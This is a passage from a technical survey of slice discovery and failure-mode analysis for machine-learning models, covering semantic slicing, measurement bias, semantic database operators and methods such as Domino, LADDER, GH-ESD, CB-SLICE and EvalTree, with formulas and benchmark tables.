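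Statisticians have the same problem when they infer people's race from names and addresses. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) show in *ℓBISG* that assigning each person to the most likely group shrinks a measured disparity towards zero, provided that the outcome doesn't depend on a person's name once race and location are known. Suppose *p* is the precision, the share of people placed in a group who belong to it, and *q* is the share of people placed outside the group who belong to it. The measured disparity between the two groups is then the true one multiplied by (*p* − *q*). For a rare slice, *q* is usually tiny, so low precision causes most of the shrinkage.

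Yang and colleagues checked whether SemSlicer's slices were good enough to reveal real weaknesses. Using the best set-up without human editing, they compared a classifier's accuracy on each slice with its accuracy on the whole dataset. By the original labels, the classifiers did significantly worse on seven of the 26 slices. SemSlicer's slices revealed all seven and gave one false alarm, on "gay" in HateCheck:

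| Slice | Accuracy on whole dataset | Accuracy on slice, original labels | Accuracy on slice, SemSlicer's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck: trans | 69.4% | 53.3% | 52.7% |
| HateCheck: disabled | 69.4% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| HateCheck: gay (false alarm) | 69.4% | 70.6% | 63.8% |
| CivilComments: female | 93.5% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| CivilComments: homosexual | 93.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| CivilComments: Muslim | 93.5% | 87.3% | 88.5% |
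| CivilComments: black | 93.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| CivilComments: white | 93.5% | 81.4% | 78.1% |

For five of the seven real weaknesses, the gap was smaller with SemSlicer's labels, as the formula predicts. The gap for "homosexual" fell by almost half, from 10.7 points to 5.7. The gaps for "trans" and "white" grew, which may have happened by chance or because the labelling errors weren't independent of the classifier's errors. Finding all seven weaknesses is encouraging, but a method that detects only two-thirds of real weaknesses would find all seven about 6% of the time.

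Yang and colleagues don't explain the false alarm, but their figures suggest that the "gay" slice also included the texts about trans people. A slice containing all the texts from both groups would have an F1 of about 0.71 and an accuracy of about 63%, close to the 0.697 and 63.8% for SemSlicer's slice. If so, the classifier looked weak on texts about gay people because it was weak on texts about trans people.

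As with keyword slices, missed members can bias the result if the labelling model finds only the obvious ones. Suppose that 100 of the 200 comments that insult moderators are openly abusive and the other 100 are phrased as compliments. A classifier that is right on 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second is right on 70% of all 200. If the labelling model finds only the openly abusive comments, the slice has perfect precision but a measured accuracy of 90%. With overall accuracy at 93%, the gap looks like 3 points instead of 23. This could easily happen in practice, because indirect wording can cause errors in both the labelling model and the classifier.

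The bias can also go the other way. If a toxicity classifier overreacts to the word "Muslim", most of its mistakes will be on comments that contain the word. A slice of only the comments containing it will overstate the classifier's error rate on comments about Muslims in general.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which guessing applicants' groups exaggerates the difference in approval rates. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Each neighbourhood has 100 applicants. In the rich one, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B, and in the poor one the numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for A and 30% for B, a difference of 40 points. An auditor who assigns each applicant to the neighbourhood's majority group will put all the approved applicants in A and all the rejected ones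 in B, and will measure a difference of 100 points.

To check for these biases, an evaluator can judge a random sample of the selected records by hand. This gives an estimate of *p* and lets the evaluator measure the tested model's accuracy on the true members alone, leaving out records that the labelling model included by mistake. Finding missed members takes more work because the evaluator also has to sample the rejected records. If 50 members are among 9,800 rejected comments, a random sample of 200 will contain about one.

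Small gaps need more care than large ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and these errors were more often missed effects than false positives. Near the usual threshold for statistical significance, the error rate approached 70%.

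SemSlicer's record of one wrong verdict in 26 looks much better, but the seven weaknesses it found were gaps of 6 to 22 points, and Baumann and colleagues found that errors were rarer when effects were larger. Their error rates may not carry over to slices, because they used language models to label outcomes, such as the political position of a text. They also found that using only human labels, even as few as 100, kept false positives to around 10%. An evaluator who suspects a small gap may be better off labelling a modest sample by hand than running the labelling model on more data.

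### Criteria that change on sight of the data

All these calculations assume that the user knows what the slice should contain. Yang and colleagues also tried SemSlicer with one researcher, who was studying how closely a language model's judgements of social situations match those of people from different backgrounds. The researcher wanted to know whether the match depended on the text's topic, so the team prepared slices for "gender", "age" and four other criteria.

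The "gender" slice contained many texts whose only connection with gender was a pronoun such as "she". SemSlicer had followed the criterion correctly, but the researcher saw the result and realised they wanted texts about gender-related power imbalance. The team then spent seven minutes making three new slices, one for power imbalance in general, one for gender-related imbalance and one for age-related imbalance. This time the researcher agreed that most of the texts belonged, and came to accept some doubtful ones, including one about a mother-in-law.

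The case had only one participant, who came from the team's own contacts, so it can't show how often this happens, but the same thing happened in other studies. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people graded the output of a language model that extracted names from tweets. Two of them first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then relaxed this to most items after seeing the output. The paper's term for this is "criteria drift". In *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025), ten people used a tool for analysing documents with language models, and all of them wrote instructions before reading through the documents. One participant asked whether patients trusted their doctors, got "true" for every transcript, and switched to a five-point scale.

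The researcher who replaced "gender" had worked out what the original question was about, but the two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have lowered their standard to suit the model. An evaluator who loosens a slice's description in the same way could end up measuring whatever the labelling model can easily recognise.

People may also choose the wording that gives the most striking result. The researcher in the SemSlicer study saw each slice's score while inspecting its texts. In the slice about age-related power imbalance, the researcher then found that the model agreed best with millennials and much less with people over 40. This difference may be real, but a few large differences will arise by chance when someone compares several slices and age groups. It would be safer to settle the criterion by reading texts with the scores hidden, then measure the gap on fresh data.

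### Semantic operators

Database researchers have developed the same technique for a different purpose. An ordinary database filter needs an exact condition, such as a price below $20. *Semantic Operators* (2024) introduced a type of database operation whose condition is a sentence in ordinary language. To run a semantic filter, the system gives a language model the sentence and one record at a time, and keeps the records that get a "yes". If *T* is the table, *l* the sentence and *M* the model's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), the result is:

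$$\{\, t \in T : M(t, l) = 1 \,\}$$

This is a slicing function, and it does the same job as SemSlicer's last step. *SemBench* (Lao, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two commercial data platforms, Snowflake and Google's BigQuery, now offer semantic operators. Some systems also accept images and sound. In BigQuery, the condition `AI.IF(pic, 'the picture shows a red car')` selects pictures of red cars. An evaluator whose test set is in such a database can therefore define a semantic slice in one line, but this does not check whether the description is a good one.

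Running a large model on every record is expensive, so many systems take shortcuts, and some guarantee the accuracy of the result. *Semantic Operators* guarantees that the result will be close to what the full procedure would have produced with the same strong model, which may differ from what a person would choose. The more recent system *PROBE* (2026) likewise does not assume that the model's labels are correct. If the model recognises only 60% of the comments a person would include, a shortcut that keeps 95% of the model's selection will still miss roughly 40% of those comments.

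A labelling model's answers to related questions can also conflict. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) saves money by reusing earlier answers. For instance, if a filter for sports has rejected a document, a later filter for baseball can skip it. The system checks samples of the reused answers and repairs the result where necessary. With every model tested, inconsistent answers across related filters added to the cost of repairs. An evaluator who divides a slice into smaller ones should expect the same problem. For example, the model may put a text under "gender-related power imbalance" but not under "power imbalance".

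Labelling each record separately also works poorly when a criterion depends on the other records. Sun, Zeighami and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Data Processing with Holistic Data Understanding*, give the example of sorting an online shop's support tickets by urgency. A ticket about a fault on the website is urgent if the rest concern routine maintenance, but not if the rest report serious security problems. A model that processes one ticket at a time has no information about the rest. Putting many tickets into one prompt doesn't solve this, because language models become less accurate as their input gets longer.

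Their method, HOLDUP, labels difficult records jointly:

1. It repeatedly shows a language model small random samples of the records and asks which ones belong to the same class.
2. For each pair of records, it calculates how often the model put them in different classes. If the model separated two tickets in three of the six samples that contained both, their score is 0.5.
3. It groups the records so that pairs with low scores mostly end up together and pairs with high scores mostly end up apart.
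4. It assigns a class name to each group, considering all the groups at once so that no two get the same name.

When money is limited, HOLDUP labels the easier records one at a time and reserves the joint procedure for the rest.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on ten classification datasets, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Average accuracy was 0.66 when the model labelled records one at a time and 0.80 with HOLDUP. Simpler ways of supplying context scored lower, with 0.43 for labelling records in batches and 0.59 for having the model first write guidelines from a sample. HOLDUP improved accuracy little where the classes were clearly distinct, such as artists and athletes, and often improved it most where there were many similar classes, such as the subject areas of scientific papers.

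HOLDUP could produce a slice by classifying records as "in" or "out". But the ten datasets it was tested on had 4 to 38 classes each, and none was used to test a rare slice. By default, HOLDUP would group records for a two-class task in batches of 200. A slice with 0.5% of the data would average one member per batch, leaving few members to group together.

Joint labelling also makes slice membership depend on the rest of the dataset. That suits a relative criterion such as "urgent", but it makes a model's accuracy harder to compare from month to month. The same ticket could be in the slice in March and out of it in April, so the accuracy gap could change even if the model had not.

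Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, offer a partial remedy called Attune, a tool that scores records on a scale by comparing them with one another, then derives written criteria and rules from the results. In one example, GPT-4.1 scored two simulated casualties separately and gave both the highest severity, although clinicians rated one of them two levels lower. With Attune, a clinician can read and correct the rule behind a score. An evaluator could do the same for a slice and keep the corrected rule fixed from one month to the next.

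## Finding slices that nobody specified in advance

Rules, seed examples and written descriptions only help once someone suspects a particular slice. Slice discovery methods don't require that, but a person may still have to work out what each group's members have in common.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues define the problem for a trained classifier and a dataset of *n* labelled examples. They assume that the data contain some true slices, each of which matches a concept that a domain expert would know. On each one, the classifier does worse than on the rest of the data by more than a chosen margin. The method receives the classifier and the labelled examples, but not the true slices. It returns a set of slicing functions ψ, which succeeds if:

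$$\text{for every true slice } u \text{ there is a } v \text{ such that } P\big(S_u = 1 \mid \psi_v(x, y) = 1\big) > \beta$$

Here *S*ᵤ is 1 for members of true slice *u*, and β is the precision a returned group must exceed. If β is 0.8 and a returned group contains 50 X-rays, more than 40 of them must belong to the true slice.

A high error rate in the returned group would be a poor substitute for this criterion. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a method returned only the other 10%, the classifier's accuracy on that group would be 0%, and the user might conclude that the classifier always fails on such pictures.

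The criterion also doesn't measure recall. If a classifier fails on all zebras, a method that returns only zebras with people still passes, although its user would draw too narrow a conclusion. Plumb and colleagues therefore also require that the matching groups together cover a minimum share of the true slice.

### How Domino works

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, has three steps: embed, slice and describe.

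Domino computes embeddings with a model trained on pairs of inputs and texts, so that a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". For photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP would represent medical data poorly, so Domino's developers trained similar models on chest X-rays and on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), paired with doctors' reports.

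**Slice.** Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of hidden groups and estimates the groups that best account for it. An ordinary mixture model would look only at the embeddings. Domino's is "error-aware" because it also uses each example's correct label and the classifier's prediction. It maximises:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

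- *P*(*S*ⱼ) is the share of the data in group *j*.
- *P*(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) measures how well the embedding of example *i* fits group *j*, which the model pictures as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with its own centre and spread.
- *P*(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) is the share of group *j* that has the same correct label as example *i*.
- *P*(ŷᵢ | *S*ⱼ) is the share of group *j* for which the classifier gives the same answer as for example *i*.
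- γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to embeddings.

Suppose an X-ray fits groups A and B equally well except for the classifier's answer, which it shares with 90% of A and 10% of B. With γ = 1, the X-ray is nine times as likely to belong to A. With γ = 10, the value the team used, it is about 3.5 billion times as likely. Without a large γ, the many numbers in an embedding could outweigh the single label and prediction. This is probably why Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that adding the size of the classifier's error to the embedding often failed. Raising γ tends to produce groups that have more errors but are less coherent.

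Domino fits 25 groups. The classifier will do well on some of them, so Domino keeps only those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of correct labels.

**Describe.** To name a slice, Domino averages its members' embeddings and subtracts the average for the most common class in the slice. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and picks the phrase *t* with the highest dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add the results):

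$$\text{name} = \arg\max_{t}\; t \cdot (\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}})$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for how bird-like a picture is and one for how snowy. A slice of bird pictures averages (4, 3), while all bird pictures average (4, 1). The word "bird" has the embedding (1, 0) and "snow" has (0, 1). If the slice average were used directly, "bird" would score 4 and "snow" 3, so the slice would get the name of its class. Subtracting the class average from the slice average leaves (0, 2), so "bird" scores 0 and "snow" scores 2, and the slice is named "snow".

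A slice's name can only come from the list. For one collection of photographs, the team made the list by putting each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For X-rays, they used about 160,000 texts from doctors' reports.

### The test on 1,235 planted slices

Scoring a slice discovery method requires models with known weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues made some. They used existing labels to choose a slice, then altered the training data in one of three ways:

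- For a rare slice, they cut a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For a correlated slice, they made the label go together with an irrelevant feature, as pneumothorax does with chest drains. The classifier should then fail on examples that break the pattern.
- For a mislabelled slice, they gave between 1% and 30% of a subclass the wrong label.

They trained a classifier on each altered dataset and kept the cases in which it did clearly worse on the planted slice:

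| Data | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEGs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The main measure was precision at 10, the share of the ten most likely members of the best-matching group that belong to the planted slice. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

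The team's headline result is that Domino named 35% of slices correctly. They scored names only on photographs and counted synonyms as correct. Domino's first choice was right for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlated slices and 39.0% of mislabelled slices. These percentages are out of all the planted slices in photographs, including those Domino didn't find. Guessing would almost never succeed, because there were thousands of phrases to choose from.

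The mixture model was less useful for correlated slices, which made up 706 of the 1,235. On correlated slices in photographs, a much simpler method beat it. That method groups examples by their correct label and the classifier's prediction, which for pneumothorax gives four groups: detected, missed, falsely flagged and correctly cleared. If a classifier relies on chest drains, most of the cases it misses will have none, so the "missed" group already resembles the slice. On rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, however, Domino's average precision at 10 was 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method.

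The benefit of learning from captions is also uncertain. In a separate test on photographs with simulated classifiers, CLIP's embeddings scored 9 points higher than those of a model trained without captions. With real classifiers, the two did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 points. For photographs, CLIP's main advantage may be that it can supply names for slices.

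### Variants of the search

Domino's mixture model took its inspiration from an earlier method by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*. Spotlight doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It searches the classifier's internal representation for one region at a time where the average loss is high. (Loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, so confident mistakes have the highest loss.) If *x*ᵢ is the representation of example *i* and ℓᵢ its loss, Spotlight chooses a centre μ and a width, set by τ, to solve:

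$$\max_{\mu,\tau} \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S, \qquad k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\, 0\big)$$

An example at the centre of a region has a weight *k* of 1, and the weight falls to 0 further out. Without the minimum total weight *S*, the best region would contain only the example with the highest loss. The team set *S* to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. After finding one region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples in it and searches again.

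d'Eon and colleagues tried this on 20,000 Amazon reviews and a model that rates them as positive or negative. The first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently rated as negative because it had learned only from English. The individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all labelling mistakes, such as a complaint stored with a four- or five-star rating. Searching for a region therefore found a failure mode that reading the worst errors would probably have missed. The team judged these groups by eye, though, and found the results on chest X-rays and on a question-answering dataset more ambiguous.

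PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, clusters the images of one class in a much simpler space:

1. It compresses the classifier's internal representation of each image to two numbers, a position on a plane. For this it uses scvis, a tool first used to identify types of cell.
2. It adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class, with an adjustable weight.
3. It fits a Gaussian mixture model and chooses the number of clusters by a standard statistical criterion.
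4. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

Under this ranking, a cluster with 10 errors among 20 images (0.5 × 10 = 5) comes before one with 30 errors among 300 (0.1 × 30 = 3) and one with 2 errors among 2 (1 × 2 = 2).

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) adapts Domino's approach to text classifiers. Its method, Edisa, replaces the correct label with the difference between that label and the classifier's predicted probabilities, so it can separate confident mistakes from narrow ones. If the correct answer is the first of two classes, a confident mistake of (0.1, 0.9) gives (0.9, −0.9), while a narrow one of (0.45, 0.55) gives (0.55, −0.55).

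Hua and colleagues explain a group by checking which of 38 linguistic features, such as negation or tense, are unusually common in it. In one of their examples, a classifier accepted ungrammatical superlatives, as in "That's a kindest answer that I ever heard." All these methods depend on the model choosing from a fixed set of answers, so general-purpose language models, which write free text, need different methods.

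### What planted slices leave untested

Domino's benchmark tested classifiers with one planted slice each, but a real model may have several weaknesses. To see whether this matters, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains a classifier to predict whether a picture contains a square. SpotCheck plants a slice, such as pictures with both a square and a circle, by giving those pictures the wrong label during training.

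They made 100 such classifiers with one to three planted slices each. A slice counted as found if groups with a precision of at least 0.8 together covered at least 80% of it. They also ran a test on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with both thresholds lowered to 0.5:

| Method | Slices found, generated pictures | False discoveries, generated pictures | Slices found, COCO photographs |
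|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Every method found a smaller share of the slices when a classifier had more of them, often because it merged two slices into one group. So Domino's 36% may be too high for models with several weaknesses. Scores were much lower on photographs, despite easier thresholds, which suggests that results on the generated pictures are a poor guide to how much a method will find in practice.

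The false-discovery rates need even more caution. To call a returned group false, an evaluator must know all of a model's weaknesses, which is only possible with generated data. In real photographs, a group that matches no planted slice might be an unknown failure mode. But SpotCheck's classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them. Nearly every error therefore fell in a planted slice, leaving few scattered errors that a method could mistake for a pattern.

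Planted failures may also differ from natural ones, as Plumb and colleagues acknowledge. When they tried to plant slices in COCO, only 65 of 90 classifiers learned all the intended weaknesses. A deeper problem is that existing labels cover only characteristics someone has already thought of, while the purpose of slice discovery is to find the others.

Every classifier in these tests had a weakness to find, so the tests don't show what a method would return for a model without one. They also don't show whether a person could interpret the groups, which a later user study of Domino and PlaneSpot examined. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that their tool could give developers a false sense of security.

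### Starting from words

Domino forms a group first and looks for a name afterwards. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, reverse the order. Their method asks a language model for failure hypotheses, then checks each one against the images. For a given class, such as X-rays with pneumothorax, it works as follows:

1. LADDER averages the classifier's internal representations of the images it got right and of those it got wrong, after converting both to a space shared with text. It subtracts the second average from the first.
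2. It retrieves the sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports. They should describe what the correctly classified images have and the others lack.
3. A language model reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. It also writes five sentences describing each attribute.
4. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to those five sentences and treats images with low scores as lacking the attribute.
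5. It compares error rates. If the error rate without the attribute exceeds the rate for the whole class by at least 10%, the images without it form a slice.

The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and reported a total language-model cost of about $28. Their instructions left out words such as "water" and "tube" that could give away the attributes. For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes (also called chest drains), which GPT-4o proposed as an attribute. The classifier was right on about 98% of the cases that LADDER treated as having tubes and 31% of the others.

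Earlier studies of chest drains showed that the shortcut is real, but this gap is probably exaggerated. LADDER sorts images into those with and without a tube using the classifier's own representations of them. If the classifier failed to recognise an X-ray as pneumothorax, its representation of that X-ray may be unlike any sentence about treated pneumothorax, even if the X-ray shows a tube. Some X-rays could then end up in the "without" group because the classifier got them wrong. Using a radiologist's labels would avoid this problem.

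LADDER can also look for patterns in metadata, which avoids the problem because recorded values determine who belongs to each group. In a breast-cancer dataset, it found a 19.5-point difference in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. Nobody had to choose age in advance, but it had to be in the records.

The method depends heavily on the text it is given. Ghosh and colleagues tried replacing that text with descriptions written by a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). The descriptions worked about as well as captions for ordinary photographs, but worse than radiologists' reports for chest X-rays. An attribute that no report mentions is unlikely to become a hypothesis unless the language model generates it without a cue from the text.

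### Relations between objects

Image classification gives one answer per image, while object detection draws a box around each object and segmentation marks each object's exact outline. Errors in detection and segmentation often involve how objects relate to each other. For example, a detector may miss a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden" would not record what is hiding it.

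In December 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, introduced a method for these cases. A language model first lists situations likely to be difficult, such as bicycles at night. A vision-language model then describes parts of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features into more hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the vision-language model judges whether each relevant region of an image fits. GH-ESD converts its raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

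$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

With scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", *c* is 0.88. If the hypothesis describes a real failure mode, errors should become more common as *c* rises. GH-ESD takes the regions with *c* above 0.5, sorts them and moves a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line relating errors to *c*, and it accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

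This is a lenient test, because one steep window is enough to pass. Suppose a window holds five regions with scores of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the detector is wrong only on the last two. The slope is 3, fifteen times the threshold, although two errors among five regions could easily fall that way by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version based on rank correlation and statistical significance, which did about as well overall (an F1 of 0.78, against 0.77 for the lenient test).

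The GH-ESD paper introduces a benchmark of about 12,000 images for comparing methods. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and one segmentation model and defined 42 slices, 21 for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, the best earlier method, which searches combinations of tags. The lead was larger for the top 20 regions (0.66 against 0.53), but it almost disappeared for the top five when HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD (0.78 against 0.77).

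GH-ESD also returned a more manageable list of 102 slices, compared with HiBug2's 3,666. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 74% of GH-ESD's slices as related to one the researchers had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. But GH-ESD also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its hypotheses, so the classifications may be biased towards their wording.

Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. This made the benchmark easier than real use in one important respect, because it removed the scattered errors that might produce a false trend. As with SpotCheck, the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on an unaltered model.

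Most of GH-ESD's success came from hypotheses based on the language model's prior knowledge of the task. Those hypotheses alone scored 0.62, hypotheses drawn from the images scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. This suggests that GH-ESD is better at listing and checking known difficulties than at finding problems peculiar to one dataset. Zhang and colleagues say that the hypotheses may be incomplete.

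### When the description is not the cause

CLIP or a language model can describe a slice accurately without identifying why the classifier fails on it. Suppose a classifier misses birds in snow, and most of those birds are white. "Snow" is a fair name for the slice, but if the classifier fails because the birds are white, collecting more pictures of snow may not help. Comparing error rates with and without snow would not show whether snow or color causes the errors, because most of the white birds would be in the snow pictures.

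*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to methods that take their explanations from an outside model. For one slice of women whom a classifier had labelled as men, Domino's explanation was "man" and another method's was "native". Domino's explanation came from CLIP, which may have made a similar mistake to the classifier's.

CB-SLICE uses a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. An evaluator can change a predicted concept and see how the class prediction changes. CB-SLICE uses these changes to find slices in three steps.

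First, it takes the examples the model got wrong and finds the concepts with the most influence on its answers. For concept *i*, which the model predicts with probability *c*ᵢ, the influence is:

$$T_i = (1 - c_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + c_i\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

*D* measures how far the class probabilities move when CB-SLICE sets the concept to absent (0) or present (1). If *c*ᵢ is 0.8 and the two changes move the probabilities by 0.5 and 0.1, the influence is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

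Second, it clusters the errors by the model's confidence in each influential concept, favouring groups whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. Third, it changes each concept again and measures how much this alters an example's probability of belonging to its group. The explanation consists of the concepts with the largest effect and whether the model predicted them correctly.

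One slice found by CB-SLICE contained land birds that the model had classified as waterbirds. The explanation included a wrong prediction of "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The background couldn't be the whole reason, since the model was right on about 80% of land birds pictured on water. In another test, where the model had to add two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found a group in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. Sometimes every concept in the explanation was correct, which suggested that the combination of concepts was too rare in training for the model to learn.

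Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known weaknesses. These are the results for one of their two ways of training the model:

| Dataset | Precision at 10, Domino | Precision at 10, CB-SLICE | Share of whole group in the known slice, Domino | Share of whole group in the known slice, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
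| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Konforti and colleagues recognise that part of this lead comes from clustering only errors. If most of a model's errors belong to the known slices, even a random group of errors will score well. A baseline that grouped errors at random would show how much the concepts add. As in the zebra example, it is also impossible to tell from a group made only of errors how often the model fails on similar inputs.

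Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method on the same dataset. Domino's precision at 10 on Waterbirds is 0.62 in this table and 0.53 with an ordinary classifier, but 1.00 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. LADDER scored 0.86 in those tests, below Domino, whereas Ghosh and colleagues found that LADDER did better. Differences in the validation images and in the number of groups each method returns may explain some of this. The methods differ more clearly on harder data such as NICO++, a set of photographs in which objects tend to appear against particular backgrounds. On this dataset, Zhang and colleagues report 0.24 to 0.27 for Domino and 0.64 to 0.69 for GH-ESD.

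CB-SLICE's explanations are more closely tied to the model than a caption is, but they don't fully establish what causes the errors. The method's first step measures which concepts affect the model's answer, and its third measures which concepts define the group. Neither step measures whether correcting a concept would make the answer right. An evaluator could test that by setting the concept to its true value and counting how many errors disappear.

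CB-SLICE's main limitation is that it works only with a concept bottleneck model, which needs a list of concepts and, usually, labels for them. For Waterbirds, the list had 112 concepts describing parts of birds, plus the background. The lists for all four datasets included the features that defined the known slices. If a developer leaves out the feature responsible for a failure, CB-SLICE can't identify that feature.

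Most classifiers in use aren't concept bottleneck models. Konforti and colleagues suggest training one for the analysis or building one on top of an existing classifier. But a model trained for the analysis may make different mistakes from the classifier in use, and its explanations would then have the same weakness as those from any other outside model.

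## Describing the failure modes of general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model has no fixed task, unlike the classifiers that Domino examines. The same model may solve an equation, edit a job application and write a program, so evaluators have to decide what a slice is and what counts as an error.

The slice is usually a described skill, such as "simplifying trigonometric expressions", or a kind of request, such as "proofreading an academic paper". It can be hard to decide whether an example belongs to a slice, because one maths problem may need several skills and two people may disagree about which matters most.

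Errors are easy to define for questions with a right answer, but harder to define for open-ended requests, such as writing a job application. For these requests, evaluators often show two models' responses to people or to an LLM judge (a language model that scores other systems' outputs) and ask which is better. A model then "fails" when the other model's response is preferred, so the result depends on which models are compared and who or what judges them. Evaluators can also avoid having to define errors by measuring how well a model predicts existing human-written text.

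### A tree of skills

*EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns a model's results on a benchmark (a standard set of test items) into a weakness profile, a list of skills the model lacks. For example, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements in the MATH benchmark, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

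Their tool, EvalTree, first organises the benchmark in four stages:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each item with its correct solution and writes a phrase describing the skill it needs, leaving out the details of the question.
2. Another model computes an embedding of each phrase. A problem about a ladder and one about a ship can therefore lie close together if both need the same trigonometry.
3. The k-means algorithm divides the items into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way, which produces a tree.
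4. GPT-4o mini describes each branch by summarising the descriptions directly below it, working from the single items up to the whole benchmark.

Unlike Domino, EvalTree forms its groups without looking at the tested model's answers. The same tree can therefore serve for many models.

EvalTree then calculates the model's accuracy on every branch and looks for branches where it is significantly below a threshold τ, which the user chooses. If the model got *c* of a branch's *n* items right, the test asks how likely a model with a true accuracy of τ would be to get *c* or fewer:

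$$P(X \le c) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i}\, \tau^{i} (1-\tau)^{n-i}$$

The branch counts as weak if this probability is below 0.05. With a threshold of 50%, a branch of 100 items is weak if the model gets 41 or fewer right, and a branch of 20 is weak if it gets 5 or fewer right. A branch of 5, the smallest size allowed, is weak only if the model gets every item wrong.

EvalTree adds a weak branch to the profile only if every branch directly below it with at least 20 items is also weak. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic operations within it, "algebra" would be too broad a description, so EvalTree looks further down the tree for the weak branches.

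A large tree has many branches, and some will look weak by chance. EvalTree does not correct for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for it when choosing τ, but that doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, so checking the profile on new items is important.

### Predicting failures on new items

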